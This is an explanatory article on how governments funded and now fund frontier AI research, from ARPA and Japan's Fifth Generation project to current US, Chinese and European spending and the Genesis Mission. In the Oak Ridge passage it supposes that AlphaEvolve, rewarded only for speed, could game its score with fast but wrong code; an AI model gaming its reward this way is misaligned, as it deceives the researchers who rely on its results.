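# Governments in frontier AI research, and whether their role will last

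## How governments funded AI research and companies took over

Governments have taken part in artificial intelligence (AI) research since the 1950s. From the 1960s to the 1990s, one agency of the US Department of Defense paid for most of the AI research in the United States. Private companies now build nearly all of the most capable AI systems. Governments regulate those companies, occasionally invest in them, and buy and test their systems.

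An AI model, in the current sense, is a program that learns its behaviour from data, a process called training. A frontier model is one whose general capability is at or near the highest reached at the time, and frontier AI research means designing, training and testing such models. Training and running a model both take computing power, or compute. Several leading companies aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that matches skilled humans across most intellectual work. Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue the aims and respect the limits that people intend. A state actor is a government, or a body that it owns, controls or directs. This includes a national laboratory but not a professor with a government grant.

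"Government leadership" in AI can mean that one country is ahead of the others, or that states are ahead of companies. The first can be true without the second, since the United States could lead every other country while its government built none of the leading models.

A state can take part in six ways, often in several at once. As a funder, it pays others to do research. As a builder, it does the work in its own laboratories or through a body it directs. As a customer, it buys finished systems, and its large orders steer what companies make. In the 1950s, IBM earned more from custom military systems, such as the hardware for the SAGE air-defence network, than from its new standard computers, according to Thomas Haigh's *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* in Communications of the ACM. As a gatekeeper, the state decides who may sell, obtain or release a technology. In a mild example, federal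 officials rather than IBM managed the delivery schedule for early units of the 701, the company's first commercial computer. As a shareholder, the state owns part of a company, with a claim on its profits and sometimes a vote in its decisions. As an evaluator, it tests systems and reports how well or how safely they work.

### ARPA and the university laboratories

Companies and a charity paid for much of the earliest work. Claude Shannon wrote his 1950 papers on computer chess at Bell Laboratories, IBM lent people and support, and the Rockefeller Foundation gave $7,500 for the 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College where researchers set out an agenda for the new field. IBM later lost enthusiasm, and an internal report of about 1960 strongly opposed broad support for AI, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a history of American government support for computing.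 By then the military was already funding AI research. The Air Force, through the RAND Corporation think tank, paid for nearly all of the Logic Theorist, a 1956 theorem-proving program that many people regard as the first successful AI program.

These were small projects. The scale changed in 1962, when the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA) opened an office for computing research. Its first director, the psychologist J.C.R. Licklider, argued that advanced military command systems would need AI, and he interpreted that aim very loosely. He and his successors funded the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Carnegie Mellon, Stanford and the Stanford Research Institute. Project MAC, an MIT programme on sharing one computer among many users, spent about a third of its $2.3 million annual budget on AI, with few specific objectives. Haigh writes in Communications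 of the ACM that ARPA required no formal competition or promised deliverables, and that it reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined. The arrangement was also cosy, since Licklider had taught at MIT, funded it from ARPA, gone back to run Project MAC, and then returned to ARPA.

The funding produced mostly trained people, methods and prototypes. Graduates of the funded laboratories started AI research at other universities and brought its methods to companies. The Stanford Research Institute built a robot, Shakey, and developed planning methods for it that remained in use after the robot was retired. DENDRAL, a Stanford program that began partly on a NASA grant and continued on ARPA money, took almost ten years to build and eventually rivalled expert chemists at predicting the structures of some classes of molecule.

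Speech recognition is the best example for tracing government money from a grant to a product. In 1971 Lawrence Roberts, by then head of the computing office, committed $3 million a year for five years to programs that could understand continuous speech. He wanted a vocabulary of 10,000 words from any speaker, but his advisers recommended 1,000 words from a limited number of speakers in a quiet room. A Carnegie Mellon program called HARPY came closest to the goals and may have exceeded them, but nobody had settled the test procedure in advance. The researchers and the agency argued over the results, and DARPA dropped the planned second phase. James and Janet Baker, doctoral students who had worked on the problem at Carnegie Mellon, took their statistical approach to IBM and later founded their own firm, Dragon Systems. With the help of several more government contracts, Dragon launched a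 general-purpose dictation program in 1997, which was 26 years after Roberts committed the money.

Government funding for AI research became harder to get in the 1970s. Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment in 1969, during the Vietnam War, restricting the Pentagon to research with a direct military use. Congress repealed it the next year, but the Pentagon kept its revised policies (Roland and Shiman, *Strategic Computing*, 2002). In Britain, the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a sceptical survey of AI for the public research council in 1973, and American officials took notice. George Heilmeier, DARPA's director from 1975 to 1977, required every proposal to state its milestones and its measure of success. He complained that AI researchers wanted "a cashier's booth set up in the Pentagon". The share of money that DARPA's computing office spent on basic research fell from about 60% at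 the start of the decade to 42% in the 1980 budget.

How much damage this did is disputed. Popular histories call 1974 to 1980 the first "AI winter". Haigh disagrees, noting that the main professional group for AI researchers grew from 1,241 members in 1973 to about 3,500 in mid-1978. Membership measures interest rather than funding, so this growth doesn't show that the elite laboratories escaped harm, but it does suggest that the field had grown beyond the work its patron funded. The elite laboratories, meanwhile, had learned the risk of depending on a few officials who could change their minds.

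### Japan's Fifth Generation and the American reply

In the 1980s governments went beyond university grants and launched large, planned programmes meant to put one country ahead of another. Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry was first, starting the Fifth Generation Computer project in 1982. The name was meant to suggest a break with four earlier generations of hardware. The project aimed to build computers that would draw logical conclusions from stored facts and rules, with many processors working at the same time. The ministry set up a dedicated institute with private firms, so it was more directly involved in building the technology than ARPA, which had funded researchers and largely left them to direct their own work.

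The project aimed to build a prototype with about a thousand processors that could make between 100 million and 1 billion logical inferences a second. The ministry covered the whole budget, about 54 billion yen over 11 years, according to the project summary relayed by Kahaner (1993) in *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary*. Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, gives the budget as $416.54 million.

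The project did fairly well as engineering. The IPSJ Computer Museum's *Start of the 5th Generation Computer Project for Knowledge-Based Information Processing* records that the institute produced five models of its parallel machine, one with 512 processors. Kahaner's summary implies a speed of around 0.2 million inferences a second per processor board. At that rate, the 512-processor machine would have reached roughly 100 million, the bottom of the target range. The institute's *R&D History of the FGCS Project* claims that the project produced the fastest symbol-processing machine, which may well be true.

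But hardly anyone wanted one. In June 1992, the New York Times reported that the project had missed many of its goals and that the computer industry had moved in another direction (reproduced in Watkins, *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*). Much of the project's software ran properly only on the institute's special machines, so the ministry had to pay for two more years of work to move it onto ordinary Unix computers. In *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, Bibel (1992) put the economic impact at the time at "probably close to zero", but he thought this an unfair test for basic research and expected the long-run effect to be large. The least disputed benefit was training. The Times credited the project with educating hundreds, perhaps thousands, of engineers in advanced computer science.

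Japan's project alarmed Washington while it still looked like a threat. DARPA announced its Strategic Computing programme in 1983, partly in response to Japan and partly as an extension of the Reagan administration's military build-up, and spent an extra $1 billion on it over ten years. The aim was to build intelligent computers that could see, hear, speak and reason. Robert Kahn, who ran the computing office, imagined a pyramid in which better chips would support better computer designs, which would support better AI software. Robert Cooper, the agency's director, wanted applications he could show to Congress and the armed services, and DARPA promised three: an assistant for fighter pilots, a self-driving land vehicle, and a battle-management system for the Navy. About 60% of the money went to industry. Total federal spending on AI research rose from $106 million in 1984 to $274 million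 in 1988.

Strategic Computing never achieved machine intelligence, and DARPA cancelled the vehicle and the pilot's assistant. But the Navy got two working planning programs, and speech recognition met or beat its targets, this time under a test procedure that both sides had agreed in advance. A logistics program also helped move supplies in the 1991 Gulf War. By the end of the 1980s, DARPA had quietly shifted the effort towards fast general computing.

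Roland and Shiman blame the failure of Strategic Computing on rapid turnover among managers and, more fundamentally, on the plan itself. Engineers can schedule a project like the Apollo spacecraft because its parts exist or are within reach. In Strategic Computing, each layer depended on inventions in the layer below, and some of those were never made. The book deserves some trust. DARPA commissioned it and later withdrew the funding, which gave the historians reasons to flatter the agency and then to attack it, yet they conclude that the programme probably spent its money as well as any government research effort.

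The Japanese and American programmes both bet badly on specialised computers. Japan built machines for the logic language Prolog. American researchers and start-ups bought expensive machines designed for LISP, the usual AI language in the United States, and the firms that made them collapsed once Sun Microsystems and others sold cheaper general-purpose workstations. The United States ended up further ahead of Japan in AI than it had been at the start. Strategic Computing was only partly responsible, since Japan had picked the wrong technical route before the Americans responded.

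### Why the lead passed to companies after 2012

Universities produced most of the leading models around 2012, when neural networks (programs that learn by adjusting many numerical connections) began to displace older methods, but very few ten years later. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) examined the quarter of 650 notable models that used the most compute for their time. University laboratories made about 65% of these models in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s. Industry-only teams made about 81% in 2022. *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research* (2024), which used a different set of 173 models, counted 25 state-of-the-art models from industry in 2022 and 2 from universities.

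These figures compare companies with universities rather than governments. Universities are a reasonable proxy for government in the United States, where the federal government has supplied the vast majority of funding for university computing research, according to the National Research Council.

The first reason companies took over was cost. Since the early 2010s, the compute used to train notable models has doubled about every six months, while Moore's law, the old rule of thumb for progress in chips, gives a doubling every two years. If a dollar buys twice as much compute every two years but the leading models need sixteen times as much, a laboratory that wants to keep up has to spend about eight times as much. No grant system grows that fast. Besiroglu and colleagues put the cost of training widely used models at tens of millions of dollars or more, whereas Project MAC's AI work cost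 less than $1 million a year in 1960s dollars.

Training a large model also requires people who can divide the work among many processors and step in when hardware fails partway through. Companies employ engineers to do this full time, while a doctoral student usually works alone or in a small team. Amazon, Google and Microsoft already owned data centres for their cloud businesses, and their researchers could use them free or at a discount. Among 2,333 papers at NeurIPS 2021, a leading machine-learning conference, groups with industry members reported hardware five times as powerful as that of other groups.

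Data also drew researchers to companies. Newer training methods let models learn from text and images that nobody had labelled by hand, which made very large collections useful, and companies had private ones. They could offer researchers that data along with better salaries and more compute. About 70% of new doctorate-holders now go straight into industry, according to *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025), and each one who leaves makes it a little harder for a university to attempt a large model.

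The sharpest contrast with the ARPA years is in who kept paying for this work. Haigh suggests that early AI depended on government mainly because it produced nothing with clear commercial potential. Once it did, money came from sources Licklider never had. Companies with profitable cloud services could pay for research out of their own income and sell the results through the same services. Outside investors supplied the rest. Venture capital for AI firms rose from about $8.3 billion in 2012 to $258.7 billion in 2025, according to the OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*. Because venture capital is a bet on future products, this growth doesn't prove that AI products already cover their costs.

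It is hard to say how much each cause contributed. Besiroglu and colleagues found that across 25 research topics, a 10% rise in compute-related words in paper abstracts was associated with a 1.73% fall in the share of papers by university-only teams. The link was modest overall but stronger in language modelling and machine translation, where companies also had products to sell. Some of the gap also exists because university researchers choose to work on a wider range of questions, many of which need little compute.

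Stronger evidence for cost comes from ProtT5-XXL, a protein model that was the largest of its type trained by a university-led team. The team could use supercomputers at Oak Ridge, a US government laboratory, but still used less than 1% of the compute behind the largest industry model. So the US government owned some of the fastest computers in the world but gave individual AI models far too little time on them to compete. China was a partial exception, since its government-sponsored laboratories gave large models much more support.

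### What public money still paid for

Governments kept paying for early-stage research. The OECD credits decades of government-funded research with AI's scientific foundations, and the people with doctorates whom companies hire still train at universities. *Innovation Lightbulb*, from CSIS, a Washington think tank that wants more federal research spending, argues that public money produces general knowledge and private money turns it into products. The argument is plausible, but the sums have become very unequal. US federal funding for non-defence AI research was about $3.3 billion in fiscal 2025, while private investment was more than $109 billion in 2024.

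None of the big state programmes listed alignment among its goals. The shift to companies later affected alignment indirectly, by changing who could examine the leading systems. Outsiders could routinely study these systems when universities built them, but now they mostly study what companies choose to release. Google published its language model BERT in 2018, and by 2021 about 3% of NeurIPS papers investigated it or ran experiments on it. Outsiders cannot do the same with a model that a company keeps private. Besiroglu and colleagues therefore want governments to buy compute for university work on safety, security and interpretability (the study of how a model arrives at its outputs), since companies may not do enough of it.

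That makes outside checking harder than it was, though state control would not necessarily have kept things open. DARPA, for example, hired Roland and Shiman to write the history of its programme but never gave them full access to its records.

Government had lost its lead over companies once before, in computing as a whole. Washington paid for about two-thirds of American computing research in the 1950s, half in 1965, a quarter by the mid-1970s and 15% by 1979. That share fell partly because of cuts and partly because private industry was growing faster. Kahn wanted Strategic Computing in part to reverse the decline, but he and his colleagues gave little attention to the personal computer, which had just gone on sale. Companies competing in that market soon spent far more on research than DARPA's billion dollars.

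So large budgets did not secure a lead for either the Japanese or the American government. Two programmes are too small a sample to show that money doesn't matter, and the companies that took over after 2012 did so largely by outspending everyone else. But both governments committed for a decade to a technical route that the market abandoned within a few years. ARPA's earlier and looser spending did better, though it had the advantage that IBM had looked at AI around 1960 and decided not to pursue most of it.

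## Which governments fund and lead AI research today

The United States leads the world in private AI investment and in the number of leading AI models. China leads in research papers, citations and patents. Europe and India trail on most measures, although India now publishes a slightly larger share of the world's AI papers than the United States. Companies are ahead of governments, having built more than 90% of the notable models of 2025.

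Most of the comparable figures come from the *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual collection of statistics from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI). In the table below, Europe includes the United Kingdom, and a dash means there is no comparable figure.

| Measure | United States | China | United Kingdom | Europe | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public AI contracts, 2013–24 | $3.9bn | – | $1.6bn | $3.7bn | – |
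| Public AI grants, 2013–24 | $15.9bn | – | – | – | – |
| Private AI investment, 2025 | $285.9bn | $12.4bn | $5.9bn | $20.9bn | $4.1bn |
| Notable AI models, 2025 | 50 | 30 | 1 | 2 | – |
| Share of AI papers, 2024 | 7.3% | 17.8% | – | 11.1% | 7.6% |
| Share of AI citations, 2024 | 12.6% | 20.6% | – | 19.5% | – |
| Share of AI patents granted, 2024 | 12.1% | 74.2% | – | 3.0% | 0.4% |
| State-backed AI supercomputers, 2025 | 41 (North America) | 85 | – | 44 (with Central Asia) | 2 (all South Asia) |
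| Data centres of all kinds, 2025 | 5,427 | 449 | 523 | – | 153 |

### Models, papers and patents

The model counts come from a list kept by the research group Epoch AI. Its staff choose models that advanced the state of the art, mattered historically or attracted many citations, so the list does not include every model. A model counts for every country where one of its authors works. Companies made 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025. Universities made one alone and five with companies. OpenAI made 19 and Google 12, while the Chinese company Alibaba made 11, so a few companies account for much of the American and Chinese totals.

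Epoch AI also keeps a broader list of every release it can document, including small models. According to Stanford HAI, by 2025 that list had 1,618 American models, 849 Chinese, 229 British and 141 French. South Asia had 21, most of them Indian.

The ranking by number of papers is different, with China first, Europe second and India narrowly ahead of the United States. These figures are uncertain because Stanford HAI could not match 39% of the 2024 papers to any country. The unmatched share jumped that year, probably because the underlying database changed, and the American share fell by three percentage points at the same time, so part of the American decline may not be real. India's lead of about 0.3 points means very little with so many papers unmatched. The count also covers only papers in English, which presumably understates China's output most.

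The United States does better on the most influential work. It contributed to 46 of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2024, and China to 41, compared with 64 and 33 in 2021. (A paper with authors in both countries counts for both.) Companies contributed only six of the top 100 in 2024, down from 17 in 2021, even as they came to build almost all the notable models. Paper counts therefore leave out a growing share of frontier AI research, because companies do much of that work and are publishing less of it.

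Patents are the most lopsided measure. China received about 98,000 of the 131,000 AI patents granted worldwide in 2024. But American patents received 52% of all citations by later AI patents between 2010 and 2024, while Chinese patents received 30%. About 44% of Chinese AI patents have never been cited, compared with 19% of American ones. Citations are an imperfect guide to importance, partly because inventors everywhere prefer to cite compatriots, but it would be hard to argue from these numbers that China produces six times as much useful invention as the United States.

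The Chinese state does a good deal of AI research itself. Government institutions contributed about 25% of China's AI papers in 2024, roughly double their 12% share worldwide. The Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state body, contributed to five of that year's 100 most-cited papers, as many as Microsoft.

### The gap between the best American and Chinese models

The usual measure of this gap is the Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two AI models' answers. The votes produce scores much like chess ratings. Fortune (2026) reports that in May 2023 OpenAI's GPT-4 had more than 1,300 points and the best Chinese model had fewer than 1,000. By February 2025 the gap was down to 5 points, between OpenAI's o1 and China's DeepSeek-R1. In March 2026 it was 39 points, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 1,503 and China's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview at 1,464, according to Stanford HAI.

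The formula used for chess ratings converts these gaps into expected shares of votes. If one model scores *d* points more than another, voters should prefer it with probability 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)). A 300-point lead means winning about 85% of votes, a 39-point lead about 56%, and a 5-point lead just under 51%. Stanford HAI also describes the March gap as 2.7%, a figure with no real meaning because the scale has no natural zero. Adding 1,000 points to every score would cut the gap to 1.6% without changing any model's chance of winning.

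Stanford HAI's conclusion that the gap "has effectively closed" is too strong. A model that wins 56% of votes is only modestly better, but the American lead grew between February 2025 and March 2026. Companies in both countries have released newer models since then, and the gap changes with each release, so one month's figure is weak evidence of a trend.

Singh and colleagues, in a 2025 analysis cited by Stanford HAI, also question the Arena itself. They argue that companies can test several private versions of a model on the site and swap them outside the public record. They also found that training on Arena-style conversations raises a model's performance on tests derived from the Arena, so a company can climb the ranking partly by tailoring its model to the voters. Both American and Chinese companies have reason to do this, so it isn't clear which country the distortion favours.

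### What Washington spends on AI research

In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body created by Congress, urged the government to double non-defence AI research funding every year, to reach $16 billion in fiscal 2025 and $32 billion in fiscal 2026. CSIS says the government spent $3.3 billion in fiscal 2025, about a fifth of the commission's target for that year.

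Even that figure is probably too high. It matches the $3,316.1 million that agencies requested for fiscal 2025, according to a budget table from NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates computing research. The same agencies spent $3,121.9 million in fiscal 2023, and Congress approved $2,977.5 million for fiscal 2024. Federal Budget IQ, a budget-analysis service, expected non-defence agencies to finish fiscal 2025 with less than the White House had requested.

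The "non-defence" label also looks wrong. Federal Budget IQ broke down the core AI part of the request by agency. The National Science Foundation had the most, $494 million, followed by DARPA with $314 million, and the rest of the Defense Department had $233 million. If the $3.3 billion includes the $547 million for DARPA and the rest of the department, as it seems to, the non-defence request was at most about $2.8 billion, roughly a sixth of the commission's target.

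Stanford HAI searched federal records for AI-related awards and found about $5.9 billion in 2024, nearly twice what Congress approved under NITRD's count for fiscal 2024. The difference seems to come mostly from what counts as AI. Stanford HAI attributes about 42% of 2024's grant money, or $2.1 billion, to the Department of Health and Human Services. According to Federal Budget IQ, the National Institutes of Health, the department's research arm, planned to spend $1.12 billion on AI in the following fiscal year. A medical project that uses machine learning to read scans could easily count as AI under one definition but not the other.

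Under either definition, the money is distributed in small grants. Stanford HAI counted 22,364 American AI grants from 2013 to 2024, with a median of $304,000. A grant of that size can support a small research team for a while, but it is far too little to pay for a frontier model.

Defence research is harder to total. The $547 million above is the Pentagon's request for core AI research in one year. Stanford HAI's award records show that the Pentagon also accounted for 74% of the $810 million that federal agencies committed in 2024 through AI contracts and "other transaction agreements", a more flexible kind of contract. It gave about 2% of AI grants as well, bringing its awards to roughly $710 million. The two totals can't be added, because some projects probably appear in both and many contracts buy finished products rather than research. Public award records also leave out classified programmes,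 so outsiders can't tell how much more the Pentagon spends on AI research in secret.

The $3.3 billion request for AI was also less than 2% of all federal research and development, which the Congressional Research Service estimates at $192.2 billion in fiscal 2025. The White House has since tried to shrink the total while protecting AI. Its request for fiscal 2026 would have cut the National Science Foundation's budget by $4.9 billion, to $3.9 billion, but kept the agency's AI and quantum funding flat, according to Axios' *Trump budget proposes big cuts to tech and science agencies* (2025). For fiscal 2027 it requested $1.2 billion for AI supercomputers and a 10% cut in non-defence research overall, according to Buntz's *The White House just proposed $1.5 trillion for Defense funding* (2026). Congress can change both requests. If it agreed to them, AI grants might survive while the mathematics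 and computer science departments that train AI researchers lost other funding.

None of these totals lists alignment separately, so a reader can't tell whether a larger AI budget would pay for more safety research or just for more capable systems.

### Comparing American and European public money

Stanford HAI reports that public spending on AI from 2013 to 2024 was $20.4 billion in the United States and $3.7 billion in Europe. These totals aren't directly comparable, because the American one includes $15.9 billion in grants, while the European one leaves grants out because the records are too patchy to use. Counting only contracts, the United States spent $3.9 billion and Europe $3.7 billion.

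This near-tie isn't reliable either. The American figures record money that agencies committed, but many European contracts are framework agreements, in which a public body agrees terms with suppliers and sets a maximum for purchases over several years. If a health ministry signs a framework worth up to $50 million and buys $5 million of software, the European total may still record $50 million. Counting these maximums overstates European spending, while leaving out grants understates it. Stanford HAI sensibly presents the two sets of results separately, though its headline figures still encourage readers to compare them.

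Within Europe, the United Kingdom signed $1.6 billion of AI contracts over the twelve years, far ahead of Germany with $505 million and France with $320 million. Some of that lead may come from better records, because Stanford HAI used only the EU-wide register of public tenders for EU countries but also searched several national registers for the United Kingdom. Germany is catching up. It signed $206.6 million of its total in 2024 alone, compared with $454.4 million for the United Kingdom that year.

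Much of this money probably went to public-service software rather than research. General government bodies accounted for about 63% of European AI contract spending in 2024, and health and education for most of the rest. A contract for a hospital's scheduling system would count in full, even though it has nothing to do with frontier AI research.

Stanford HAI's spending data don't cover China or India, so they can't settle which government spends the most on AI research.

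### Public compute

China leads in state-backed AI supercomputers, with 85 by 2025, including machines that governments share with companies. Europe and Central Asia went from 3 in 2018 to 44 in 2025, largely because of EuroHPC, through which the EU and European governments buy supercomputers together. North America had 41.

The number of publicly backed machines in a region is a poor measure of how much compute its government can use. The count gives a small cluster the same weight as an enormous one. Private companies also own most of the world's large-scale AI compute, and governments can rent it through cloud services.

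Data-centre counts have the same weakness. The United States has more than ten times as many data centres as any other country, but China comes fourth, behind Germany and the United Kingdom, so the counts are not a reliable ranking of AI compute. Stanford HAI finds that American models use more training compute than Chinese ones, though the most recent American figures are estimates because the leading companies no longer publish theirs. Even the United States relies on a foreign supplier for most of its AI hardware, because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all the leading AI chips.

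European governments have announced far more compute than they have built. The EU's "AI factories" are public centres that give researchers and companies access to EuroHPC supercomputers. (Nvidia, the chip designer, uses the same name for commercial sites that it helps telecoms companies build.) "AI gigafactories" are meant to be much larger and able to train frontier models. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for them, as part of a plan to raise €200 billion for AI. Most of the €200 billion is meant to come from private investors, so the total shouldn't be compared with government budgets.

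Britain shows how funding announcements can mislead. In 2023 a Conservative government promised £800 million for a national supercomputer in Edinburgh. The Labour government shelved it in August 2024, saying that its predecessor had never set the money aside, and in June 2025 it promised up to £750 million for a new supercomputer in the same city. The two announcements added up to as much as £1.55 billion for public compute, but neither machine had been built. Britain did finish a smaller project, Isambard-AI in Bristol, which cost about £225 million and opened fully in July 2025.

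### Private investment and Chinese state money

Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI companies in 2025, 23 times as much as they put into Chinese companies, according to Stanford HAI. British companies received $5.9 billion, French companies $4.4 billion, Indian companies $4.1 billion and German companies $3.9 billion. The American lead grew that year, as investment rose by 160% in the United States, 32% in China and 7% in Europe.

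Stanford HAI's figures for 2013 to 2025 imply that private investors put about $471 billion into American AI companies from 2013 to 2024, 23 times the $20.4 billion that the US government spent on AI over the same period. Stanford HAI sets the government's twelve-year total beside a single year of private investment, which is 14 times larger, so its comparison understates the gap.

Neither side of that comparison measures research. Private investment here means the money that AI companies raise from investors such as venture capital funds, and the companies may spend it on data centres, salaries or advertising, or may not have spent it yet. A few large deals can also make up much of the total. OpenAI raised $40 billion in a single round in 2025, about a seventh of the American total. But the figure leaves out what large companies such as Google spend on AI from their own income, which is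 a serious omission given how many notable models Google has built.

China's total is more incomplete, because the investment data exclude government guidance funds, which the state sets up to buy shares in companies in industries it wants to promote. These funds put an estimated $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023, more than the $131.8 billion that Chinese AI companies raised from private investors between 2013 and 2025. Adding the two would reduce the American lead in total investment from nearly six to one to about two and a half to one.

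That sum is rough because the periods don't match and a deal in which a state fund joined private investors might appear in both totals. It also includes 24 years of state investment, so it doesn't show current spending. Spread evenly over those years, $184 billion is less than $8 billion a year. If the funds had invested at that rate in 2025, Chinese AI companies would have received about $20 billion in all, and American companies would have received 14 times as much. The funds probably spend more now than they did in 2000, so the real gap may be smaller, but they would need to invest many times their average to close it.

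The Chinese government plans to invest more. In March 2025 it announced a $138 billion state venture capital fund for AI and other advanced technologies. Even if it spent the entire fund on AI in a single year, that would be less than half of what private investors put into American AI companies in 2025.

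## The Genesis Mission in US national laboratories

The Genesis Mission is a US government programme to speed up scientific research with AI. President Trump launched it by executive order on 24 November 2025, and the Department of Energy runs it, mainly through its 17 national laboratories. Officials present it as a way to stay ahead of China. The laboratories mostly use American companies' models or train specialised ones of their own, so the programme isn't an attempt to put the state ahead of those companies. Federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion to the programme, but little of that is clearly new money.

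The Department of Energy's launch statement sets a goal of doubling the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade, which would take growth of about 7% a year. The White House order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), doesn't mention this goal or give any measure of scientific productivity. It does require annual reports on publications, prototypes and other results. But AI makes papers easier to write, so the number of publications could double without a matching gain in knowledge.

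### The platform and the projects

The order told the department to build the American Science and Security Platform, a shared system linking federal supercomputers, scientific datasets, AI models and robotic laboratories. AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps on their own, would then do much of a research project. An agent might search old experiments for a promising alloy, simulate it on a supercomputer and send the best version to a robotic laboratory for testing. The department has unveiled the platform, but much of the data isn't ready. Darío Gil, the former IBM research director who leads the mission, says in FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* that preparing it still takes "a huge amount of effort".

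The largest planned computer is Solstice, at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois, with 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Nvidia (2025) announced it four weeks before the order, so Genesis took over an existing plan.

Universities lead 168 of the 278 projects that the Department of Energy selected in July 2026, while national laboratories lead 87, companies 19 and non-profit organisations 4, according to the department's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). Companies matter more as suppliers than as project leaders. By December 2025, 24 companies had signed agreements with the department, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, as PYMNTS's *24 Companies Join US Genesis Mission to Harness AI for Science* reported. Research teams get access to these partners' models and software, as well as time on supercomputers.

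Stan (2026), in *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*, reports more than 5,000 applications for the July round, so fewer than 6% succeeded. All but one of the winners were due to receive $500,000 to $750,000 for nine months' work, according to a *Science* report quoted by the AAU, an association of research universities. The exception was Prometheus, a $60 million project at Idaho National Laboratory. It aims to halve the development time and operating costs of nuclear reactors, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear is prominent in Genesis Mission projects*.

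In October the department added 12 larger awards, worth $159 million in total, and six small ones. One team will build a simulation of an experimental fusion device, and another will use AI to speed up calculations in particle physics. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) gives the first-year total as 297 projects. The July and October awards add up to 296, and a separate grid-planning award probably explains the difference. Most of the July teams will still be working in early 2027, so it is too soon to judge the programme by its scientific results.

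### Company models in the laboratories

The programme's announcements give no sign that the laboratories are training frontier models. The order calls for "domain-specific foundation models", meaning large models for particular fields of science, and much of what the laboratories build is narrower. Physicists have programs that simulate a fusion reactor accurately but can take weeks to run. A laboratory can train a neural network on the results of many such runs to predict the results directly. Gil says in POWER's *The Genesis Mission* that these "surrogate models" work thousands to tens of thousands of times faster. Brookhaven National Laboratory is building a similar model of the electricity grid. Neither kind of model could write an essay or answer a legal question, so they don't compete with the leading companies' products. In August 2026 the department also launched a Genesis Open Models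 Initiative, which may produce something more general.

For more general abilities, such as writing code, the laboratories turn to companies. Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee has connected AlphaEvolve, a Google system that improves computer programs, to a supercomputer named Frontier. The researchers start with an existing program and a way to score it. AlphaEvolve writes many variations, and the researchers test them to find versions that run faster or use less energy.

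Oscar Hernandez, a computer scientist at Oak Ridge, told MeriTalk, a government technology news site, that tasks that could once take months or even years now took "something like days". This is one scientist's estimate for some tasks, so it's weak evidence about how much faster research as a whole has become. Some of the time saved goes into checking the results. Hernandez said AI generates so much material that the people who verify it are becoming the bottleneck.

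His team's experience is also a small example of the alignment problem. The researchers found they had to define their goals carefully and reward correct answers. If they had rewarded only speed, AlphaEvolve could have scored well with a fast program that gave wrong results. Oak Ridge can catch such errors by testing the code and having experts review it. Checking may be harder elsewhere in the programme. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) lists, among the programme's official challenges, using AI agents to shorten the design, testing and certification of nuclear weapon components.

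Genesis otherwise does little for alignment. The order has detailed requirements on cybersecurity and on vetting the platform's users, but none on whether the models behave reliably. Gil acknowledged in February 2026 that many people in AI worry about scaling these systems so quickly. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Energy Official Believes Genesis Mission Will Unlock Rapid Scientific Discovery* (2026), he expects progress in fusion or quantum computing to win them over. That doesn't really answer the worry, since a system could be useful for fusion research and still be unsafe.

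### How much of the money is new

The $5 billion figure is hard to interpret. The White House says that more than 15 agencies will contribute research awards, funding opportunities, datasets and facilities, but it doesn't call the money new or say how much each agency is giving. *Trump administration steers $5B toward AI research* (Dahlkamp, 2026) describes the commitments as part of a wider push to steer federal science funding towards AI. If an agency counts an existing grant programme, the Genesis total rises but researchers get no extra money.

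UA.News' *US DOE announces $159M in AI grants for science*, relaying a report from *Science News*, puts the Department of Energy's own awards at $434 million for the first year. That figure overstates a year's spending, because the larger grants run for three years. It also apparently leaves out $320 million that the department announced in December 2025 to start work on the platform. insideHPC's *DOE Awards $320M for Genesis Mission, AI for Science* (2025) traces this money to the 2025 tax law and other appropriations. The tax law's share was arguably new money, but the rest came from funds that Congress had already given the department.

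Companies and other partners have promised about $2.5 billion, according to FedScoop, up from the total of just over $800 million that the Department of Energy (2026) gave in July. Most of the increase seems to come from October pledges by 11 companies, totaling $2.4 billion. The pledges give researchers extra resources, but almost entirely as computing time, access to models and other help in kind. Microsoft's $60 million, for example, consists of $40 million in credits for its cloud and AI services and $20 million in engineering and other support (Burt, 2026, *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission*).

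The Vanguard USA's *Genesis Mission gets $2.4B in compute credits from 11 firms* notes that the White House hasn't explained how the October pledges were valued. The method matters because a company that gives away computing time worth $1 million at list price may spend much less to provide it.

### Nvidia's pledge and the National AI Research Resource

Nvidia made the largest pledge, $1 billion over five years. AMD, another chip company, offered $500 million, OpenAI $200 million, and Anthropic and Google $150 million each.

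It would be misleading to describe Nvidia's pledge as $1 billion of compute for federal laboratories. Nvidia (2026) says it will support universities, quantum computing and cloud companies that work for the government, but doesn't say how much each will get. Lilly (2026), in *NVIDIA's $1 Billion Plan Aims To Supercharge America's AI Science Race*, points out that the pledge also helps Nvidia, because young scientists who learn on its chips and software will tend to keep using them. (Nvidia and the government both now write about "super intelligence" in these announcements. Lilly explains that this is the Trump administration's preferred replacement for "artificial intelligence", so it doesn't imply a system more capable than people.)

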